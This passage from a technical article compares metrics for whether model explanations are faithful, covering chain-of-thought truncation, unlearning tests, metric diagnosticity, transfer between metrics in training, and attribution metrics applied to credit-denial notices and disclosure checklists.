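Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question after four reasoning steps and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Removing any one step lowers this to 0.7, so the answer never changes. The scores for this invented example are:

| What the tester records | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of steps that change the answer (causal density) | 0 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.20 |
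| Average fall in log-probability, ln(0.9/0.7) | 0.25 |

A chain whose steps had no effect would also have a causal density of zero. The label therefore can't be used to distinguish it from a chain in which every step matters, but the probability can.

The zero also depends on the budget of one step. Each single removal lowers the model's output by 1.35 in log-odds, from 2.20 to 0.85. If the effects add, removing two steps lowers it to −0.50, a probability of 0.38, and the answer changes. A tester who kept removing steps until the answer changed would therefore report a flip point of 0.5.

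So a causal density of 0.10 doesn't mean that nine in ten steps are irrelevant. With a closed model, the tester may see only the answers, but can still estimate the probability by running each prompt many times. In this example, 20 runs would give the original answer about 18 times with the full chain and about 14 times with a step missing.

### Recording the fall in log-probability

Where the probabilities are available, the tester can record them directly. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, do this with a measure called truncation faithfulness. For a question *q*, reasoning steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and an answer *a*, the score of step *i* is

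ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − ln *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

The tester removes step *i* and everything after it, as in early answering, but records how much less likely the original answer becomes. A score of *s* means the original answer becomes *e*ˢ times less likely.

Swaroop and colleagues also replaced single steps with irrelevant facts from a similar domain. In one version they kept the later steps, and in the other the model wrote them again. The table gives the average falls in log-probability for two baseline models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on final answers without any reasoning. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic problems, while StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts:

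| Model | Test | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Truncation | 3.95 | 2.91 | 0.21 |
| | One step replaced, later steps kept | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.03 |
| | One step replaced, later steps rewritten | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Truncation | 3.47 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| | One step replaced, later steps kept | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| | One step replaced, later steps rewritten | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

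For Mistral, truncation typically makes the original answer about 52 times less likely on GSM8K but only 1.2 times less likely on StrategyQA. Without a chain of thought, the model's accuracy also falls much more on GSM8K (from 0.50 to 0.08) than on StrategyQA (from 0.77 to 0.72), so it needs its written reasoning much more for arithmetic.

Truncation has the highest score in every column, but it also removes the most. A tester who averages over every cutting point in a chain of *n* steps removes (*n* + 1)/2 steps on average, while the replacement tests change one step directly. The higher scores therefore don't show that truncation is more sensitive than the replacement tests.

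The logarithm also changes which effects count as large. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.7 scores 0.25, whereas a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 scores 0.69. Scores have no upper limit, and nonsensical text can produce very high ones. A score of 8 means the answer became about 3,000 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues excluded scores above 8 from their training data because the text was usually incoherent.

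They used the remaining examples to train models to rely more on their reasoning. They selected the training chains by the replacement test, but truncation faithfulness was also higher than in the baseline for all three models on all three benchmarks. For Mistral on GSM8K, it was 5.32, against 3.95 for the baseline. They report no significant difference in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.41, against 0.50 for the baseline, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

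### Unlearning what a step says

A model may still know a fact after the tester deletes it from the chain. Tutek and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that tries to remove the fact from the model's parameters instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the chain of thought into *T* steps.
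2. For one step, adjust the model's parameters so that the information-bearing words in it become less likely.
3. Ask the altered model the question again and check whether the answer changes.
4. Repeat with the original model for each of the other steps.

The original score is 1 if unlearning any of the steps changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Sun, Wang and colleagues add a finer score:

share of steps = number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer / *T*

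This score, which they call continuous, still depends only on labels. If unlearning any of the four steps in the invented example lowered the probability to 0.7, both scores would be zero. For a four-step chain, the share can take only five values.

The any-flip score also favours long chains. Suppose that unlearning each step has a 10% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.9ᵀ, which is 34% for four steps and 72% for twelve. The expected share of steps that change the answer is 10% for both lengths, so the share is the better score for comparing chains of different lengths.

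Unlearning avoids giving the model a damaged text, but it may damage more of the model than intended. Sun, Wang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to mathematics and code, because suppressing a number or an operator may disrupt unrelated calculations. Unlearning also tests only knowledge stated in the chain, so it too misses the influence of a hint that the chain doesn't mention.

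The tests differ in both how much they remove and what they record:

| Test | Amount removed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering, original version | The end of the chain | Whether the answer changes |
| Filler tokens, original version | The whole chain | Whether the answer changes |
| Causal density | The content of one step | Share of steps that change the answer |
| Truncation faithfulness | One step and all later ones | Fall in log-probability |
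| Unlearning, original score | One step's content, from the parameters | Whether any step changes the answer |
| Unlearning, finer score | One step's content, from the parameters | Share of steps that change the answer |

All six set in advance how much to remove each time, and none keeps removing steps until the answer changes. This makes it easier here to compare labels with probabilities than to compare stopping rules.

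### Testing the metrics on edited models

Zaman and Srivastava make that comparison with a version of Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. They create the pairs by editing what a model treats as true, because random text wouldn't be a sensible explanation.

For example, they tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric gets one point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, so random scoring averages 0.5.

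They call this causal diagnosticity and measure it on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. In the main experiments, they make the edits by adding statements to the prompt, and they supply the explanations instead of letting the tested model write them. They tested the probability version of each metric on two models, and also compared it with the label version on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B:

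| Metric | Record | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Label | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| | Probability | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | Label | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
| | Probability | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Adding mistakes | Label | 0.493 | 0.530 | 0.517 | 0.485 |
| | Probability | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 |
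| Paraphrasing | Label | 0.571 | 0.501 | 0.531 | 0.510 |
| | Probability | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 |

Recording the probability does better in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Since each pair of rows uses the same type of corruption, this is more direct evidence for recording probabilities than Chan and colleagues' comparison of comprehensiveness with DFFOT. The exception is paraphrasing, where recording the label does better on three of the four tasks.

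Most of the label scores are close to 0.5 because of ties. When an earlier version of the paper counted ties as failures, the label version of the filler-token test scored 0.008 on fact-checking. Giving half a point for each tie raised this to 0.500, which implies that about 98% of the pairs were tied and that the low score came from ties, as it did for DFMIT in Chan and colleagues' study.

The filler-token test did best overall and was the only one to beat 0.5 significantly on every task with both models. But its success may say little about removal. Its score is

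*p*(answer with the explanation) − *p*(answer with dots)

If the dots are the same for both explanations, the second term cancels when the tester compares them. The explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer then scores higher. An explanation that agrees with the fact in the prompt will probably raise confidence more than one that contradicts it. This also explains the ties, because both explanations usually lead to the same answer.

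### Noise and unreliable edits

Probability scores respond to small effects, but some of those effects come from how the tester damages the text. Early answering at a third of the characters often cuts the text off mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the rule to produce complete sentences, the two models' diagnosticity scores became more similar on three tasks but less similar on analogies.

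The filler-token test originally replaced every character of the explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots improved diagnosticity on three tasks and left it about the same on counting. The type of symbol hardly mattered. Both versions remove all the words, so the long string of dots must itself have affected the model. *FACT-E* (2026) uses controlled perturbations to separate real dependence between reasoning steps from artefacts of this kind.

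The edits don't always work either. If an edit succeeds, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was true for nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because the edits conflicted with what the model had learned about real capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava therefore consider the analogy results unreliable. Without them, the probability version still does better in eight of the 12 comparisons on Qwen.

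The way a score is calculated can affect it even more than the edits do. For the other model, Gemma 2, the probability version of the filler-token test scored 0.280 on fact-checking in the earlier version of the paper and 0.893 in the published one. The new rule for ties could have raised 0.280 to 0.64 at most, so something else must also have changed. According to the published paper, results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability lowers the score or counts the same as a fall. The paper uses the first option, on the grounds that a rise after corruption is not a sign of faithfulness.

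### Do gains on one metric carry over to others?

If all these metrics measured the same property, training a model to improve on one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues test this with a framework called FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one metric. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and score the trained model on every metric.

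They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). The metrics were probability versions of the four tests by Lanham and colleagues, the unlearning test, and CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same parts of the question influence the answer and the explanation. These are the shares of cases in which training on one metric improved another:

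| Trained on | Measured on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four text tests | Another of the four | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Unlearning | Text tests and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

Training on one of the text tests also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases across both datasets. The metrics clearly have something in common, but improving on one text test is far from a guarantee of improving on another. If gains and losses were equally likely, we would expect 36 of the 72 cases to improve.

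Scores on early answering and filler tokens improved most often after training on the other text tests, in 28 of 36 cases each. Paraphrasing scores improved in only 19 of 36, and they got worse in eight of the 12 cases where the model had trained on added mistakes. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because paraphrasing rewards a model for keeping its answer when the wording changes, while the other three tests reward it for reacting to changes. A model that reacts more strongly to any change in its reasoning could improve on those three and get worse on paraphrasing.

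They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target, but the gains are small. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly.

Combining trained models had a much larger effect. For Llama 3.1 on OpenBookQA, the early-answering score was 0.121 before training, 0.148 after training on early answering and 0.167 after training on filler tokens. Merging the parameter changes from those two runs raised it to 0.376. But the paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, went from −0.022 to −0.040.

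Sun, Wang and colleagues don't claim that their results validate any of the metrics. One of their examples shows why a higher score may not mean a more faithful explanation. Before training, a model chose "a spa trip" as a way to improve health, but its written reasoning cast doubt on that answer. After training, it chose the same answer, with the reasoning that rest is good for health. The new reasoning supports the answer better, so removing it will probably lower the answer's probability more. That could happen even if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

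## Which metric fits which use of an explanation?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect metrics to disagree even when they are calculated correctly, because the word "faithful" is too vague to measure. An explanation's accuracy can only be judged against a specific claim, and a list of importance scores can be read as several different claims. The scores may predict how much the output changes when each feature changes, rank the features, or only identify the top few. The same scores can be right on one of these readings and wrong on another.

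Shanklin and colleagues think that neither rival ideas of faithfulness nor measurement error explains most of the disagreement between metrics. The common metrics share a standard, since they all judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but they define different quantities, so they can disagree even when each is measured without error. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to classify some choices, such as what replaces removed features.

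### A formula with three parts

They write every metric in the same form:

faithfulness = *A*[ℓ(*x*, *x*′)], with *x*′ drawn from ν

Here ν gives the altered inputs *x*′ to compare with the original *x*, and the weight of each. The rule ℓ scores how well the model's response to each altered input fits the explanation, and *A* combines those scores, usually by averaging. For AOPC, the altered inputs are those with the top 0, 1, …, *L* features removed, ℓ is the fall in probability, and *A* is the mean.

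Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics this way and sort them into three families:

| Family | What the metric tests | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Whether the importance scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Whether disturbing the named features moves the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
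| Retained support and invariance | Whether the named features support the output alone, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. The two prediction gaps measure the absolute change in output when features are perturbed, for example with random noise.

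### Three metrics with three different winners

To prove that metrics can reverse each other's rankings, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. (Dividing by 20 turns it into a probability.) Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then score three attributions, here called C, D and E, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

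| Attribution | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| D | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| E | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. C has zero infidelity because it predicts the effect of each single feature exactly. But it has the worst sufficiency, because its top two features, 1 and 2, give an output of only 1 when the other two are off. E has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves only features 1 and 2.

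The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. The reversal in the proof depends on features that interact. If a model's output were the sum of separate contributions from each feature, sufficiency and comprehensiveness at the same budget would always rank explanations the same way, because the two scores would add up to the same total for every explanation.

### Where the flip point fits

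None of the eight metrics is flip-based. One of the formula's conditions is that the model's responses must not influence the choice of altered inputs. A flip-based metric seems to break this condition, because a tester who stops at the flip uses each response to decide whether to try another input.

The following reconstruction, which is not from Shanklin and colleagues, avoids this problem for a two-class model with *n* features:

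1. Compare the original with every prefix of the ranking, meaning the inputs with the top 1, 2, …, *n* features removed.
2. Score the prefix of length *k* as −*k*/*n* if the class has changed, and as −1 if it hasn't.
3. Take the maximum.

For explanation A of the ten-word review, the first two prefixes score −1, the third scores −0.3, and the rest run from −0.4 down to −1. The maximum is −0.3, the negative of the flip point. For explanation B, the maximum is −0.5. An input that never flips gets −1, which matches the convention of giving it a flip point of 1.

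After the first flip, longer prefixes can't score higher, so the tester can stop there and save model runs without affecting the result. With the maximum, the tester also doesn't have to decide how much each budget counts, whereas the AOPC ranking can depend on those weights.

The reconstruction meets the other conditions only when there are two classes. The scoring rule is allowed to use only the model's score for the original class, and with two classes, a probability below 0.5 shows that the prediction has flipped. With three classes, if the original class has a probability of 0.4, the prediction is unchanged when the other two are at 0.3 each but has flipped when one of them is at 0.5. The tester would need a different score, such as the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

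In the four-feature example, if an output below 10 counts as a flip, the prediction flips after one feature for C and after two for D and E. The flip point ranks C first, as infidelity does, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness both rank it last. The flip point belongs with the dependence metrics, but it tests the stricter claim that the named features together are enough to change the decision.

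### A credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their formula to the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules doesn't require a particular method for choosing the "principal reasons", and lenders don't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

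Their case is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, set out by Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The lender's model predicts the probability of default, and the lender refuses applicants above a threshold. To explain a refusal, the procedure picks an approved reference profile and divides the difference in log-odds between the two among the factors. With two factors, the first one's contribution is

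½ × {[*f*(*D*₁, *D*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *D*₂)] + [*f*(*D*₁, *A*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *A*₂)]}

where *f* is the log-odds of default, *D* marks the denied applicant's values and *A* the approved ones. This averages the first factor's effect over both values of the second. With more factors, the procedure averages over every order of switching them, a method called Baseline Shapley. The notice then names the *k* factors with the largest contributions.

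Shanklin and colleagues treat *k* as fixed and find a metric that ranks notices exactly as the procedure does. Since the procedure's choice always gets the top score, this metric can't be used to check whether the choice is good. They use it to see the assumptions behind the procedure.

There are good reasons to use an approved applicant close to the threshold as the reference profile. A notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved and help them see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. They warn that the nearest approved point differs for each applicant, which may be hard to explain to customers,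 and that the boundary is only an estimate.

Even among references near the threshold, the choice of reference can change the main reason given for the same applicant's score under the same model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who is using 53% of their revolving credit. Delinquency is the main reason the applicant scores worse than a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use is the main reason when the comparison is with passing applicants whose delinquency histories are more similar.

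Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

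Ranking factors by their individual effects has the opposite weakness. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They also leave the procedure's scoring rule and way of combining scores for future work.

### What each kind of metric would tell the applicant

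We can extend their example by scoring three possible notices with a budget of two factors. The figures are falls in the log-odds of default when the tester replaces factors with the reference values:

| Notice | Total contribution under the procedure | Fall when named factors are replaced | Fall when the others are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit history, delinquency | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
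| Credit history, utilisation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The second notice does better on the third column, which works like comprehensiveness. The first does better on the last column, which works like sufficiency, where a smaller fall is better, and it also does better under the procedure. The applicant can't tell from either column whether correcting the named factors would have led to approval, because neither uses the threshold.

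A flip-based metric does use the applicant's distance above the threshold. This table shows how many factors the tester must replace at each distance to turn the refusal into an approval. The procedure's order is delinquency, inquiries, then credit history. The alternative order is credit history, delinquency, then inquiries.

| Log-odds above the threshold | Procedure's order | Alternative order |
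|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 3 | 2 |
| 9.0 | 3 | 3 |

At 6.0, an applicant who corrected both factors in the procedure's two-reason notice would still be refused, while one who corrected credit history and delinquency would be approved. That is useful to know, but the flip point shouldn't determine the length of the notice. At 3.5, correcting credit history alone would reverse the decision, and a notice that stopped there would leave out delinquency, which adds 3. Under the official interpretation, a notice may not exclude any principal reason.

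The best test of a fixed-length notice is whether replacing the *k* factors it names changes the decision. This is a fixed-budget test that records the label. The notice itself sets *k*, so the usual objection that a budget is arbitrary is weaker here. The tester should also report the remaining distance to the threshold. At 6.0, the procedure's notice falls short by only 0.5, and reporting only "still refused" would hide that.

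The reference profile that best suits the notice may work poorly in this test. In the last row, the reference is only 0.5 inside the approval region, so the tester has to replace nearly everything that counts against the applicant, and the two orders tie. A more favourable reference would separate the two orders, but the tester would then be testing larger changes than the applicant needs to make.

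### Matching the metric to the use

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency at several budgets are a sensible default for comparing attribution methods on one model, because both score every method the same way and detect changes too small to flip the prediction. The flip point is a useful third score, and the obvious choice if the system returns only labels.

A flip-based metric suits decisions that depend on something being present, provided the explanation can be any length. If a filter blocks a comment, the flip point is how much of the comment its author would have to remove for it to pass. This measure is much less useful for a comment that the filter allowed.

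An auditor who checks a single output needs to test what the explanation leaves out. Congress intended credit notices partly to discourage discrimination, but a lender could hide a protected characteristic behind an innocuous reason that also affected the score. The stated reason might still have high comprehensiveness, which doesn't test the hidden one. The auditor could expose the hidden reason by disturbing the features that the explanation doesn't name, or by replacing the suspected feature directly. The auditor should record the model's score as well as the decision, because a characteristic can count against someone without changing the decision.

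Neither kind of raw score is suitable for comparing models. Normalised AOPC is the better budget metric for this, and a flip-based comparison should report the flip rate and the flip point separately. Either comparison should also include scores for random orders.

### What a study should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks for:

1. the model and the exact output explained
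2. what counts as a feature
3. the baseline or reference
4. how the method represents a missing feature
5. the path or sampling design
6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and random seeds
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are randomised
9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
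10. the known failure modes that may apply

A stability metric measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard.

Their example of a credit-risk model shows how short such a report can be. It reports 14 features, 1,000 reference records from the training data, and an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise of a stated size. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method divides attribution between them. But it omits the stability metric that the ninth item requires. It also states no threshold, because it explains the predicted probability of default rather than a refusal.

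The ninth item suggests several faithfulness metrics, none of them flip-based. A study that uses one should also disclose:

- the decision threshold, if there is one
- how many features the tester removes at a time
- how ties in the ranking are broken
- the share of inputs that never flip, and how the average treats them

For a fixed-budget metric, the equivalent details are the budgets, their weights and the rounding rule for short texts.

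### The case for a standard metric

Chan and colleagues take the opposite view and recommend that researchers always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because these two metrics had high diagnosticity and needed few model runs. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* also notes that the field has many metrics but no unified way to evaluate them. Standardising would make results comparable between papers and give researchers less room to pick the metric that favours their method.

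Zhao and Aletras found some support for this ranking of metrics. For every attribution method they tested, the comprehensiveness metrics had higher average diagnosticity than the sufficiency metrics. But to their surprise, the best-scoring attribution method still varied across their metrics.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that a test of how reliably a metric measures something can't establish that it measures the right thing. Diagnosticity can show that comprehensiveness ranks informed explanations above random ones, but not whether a credit notice should name the factors with the largest shares of the score or those whose correction would help most. Chan and colleagues' standard would also consist of two metrics that can produce opposite rankings, so researchers would still have to decide which one matters more. Sarpong and Commey conclude that studies should use several metrics, treat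 no single one as authoritative, and report where they disagree.

A shared standard makes most sense for research benchmarks, where papers compare methods for the same purpose. It could fix the budgets, the stand-in and the random baseline as well as the metric. For notices and audits, the metric has to fit the claim that someone will act on. But if lenders can choose the metric, one could try several and report the one that makes its notices look best. Choosing the metric, reference and threshold before scoring any explanation would make this harder.
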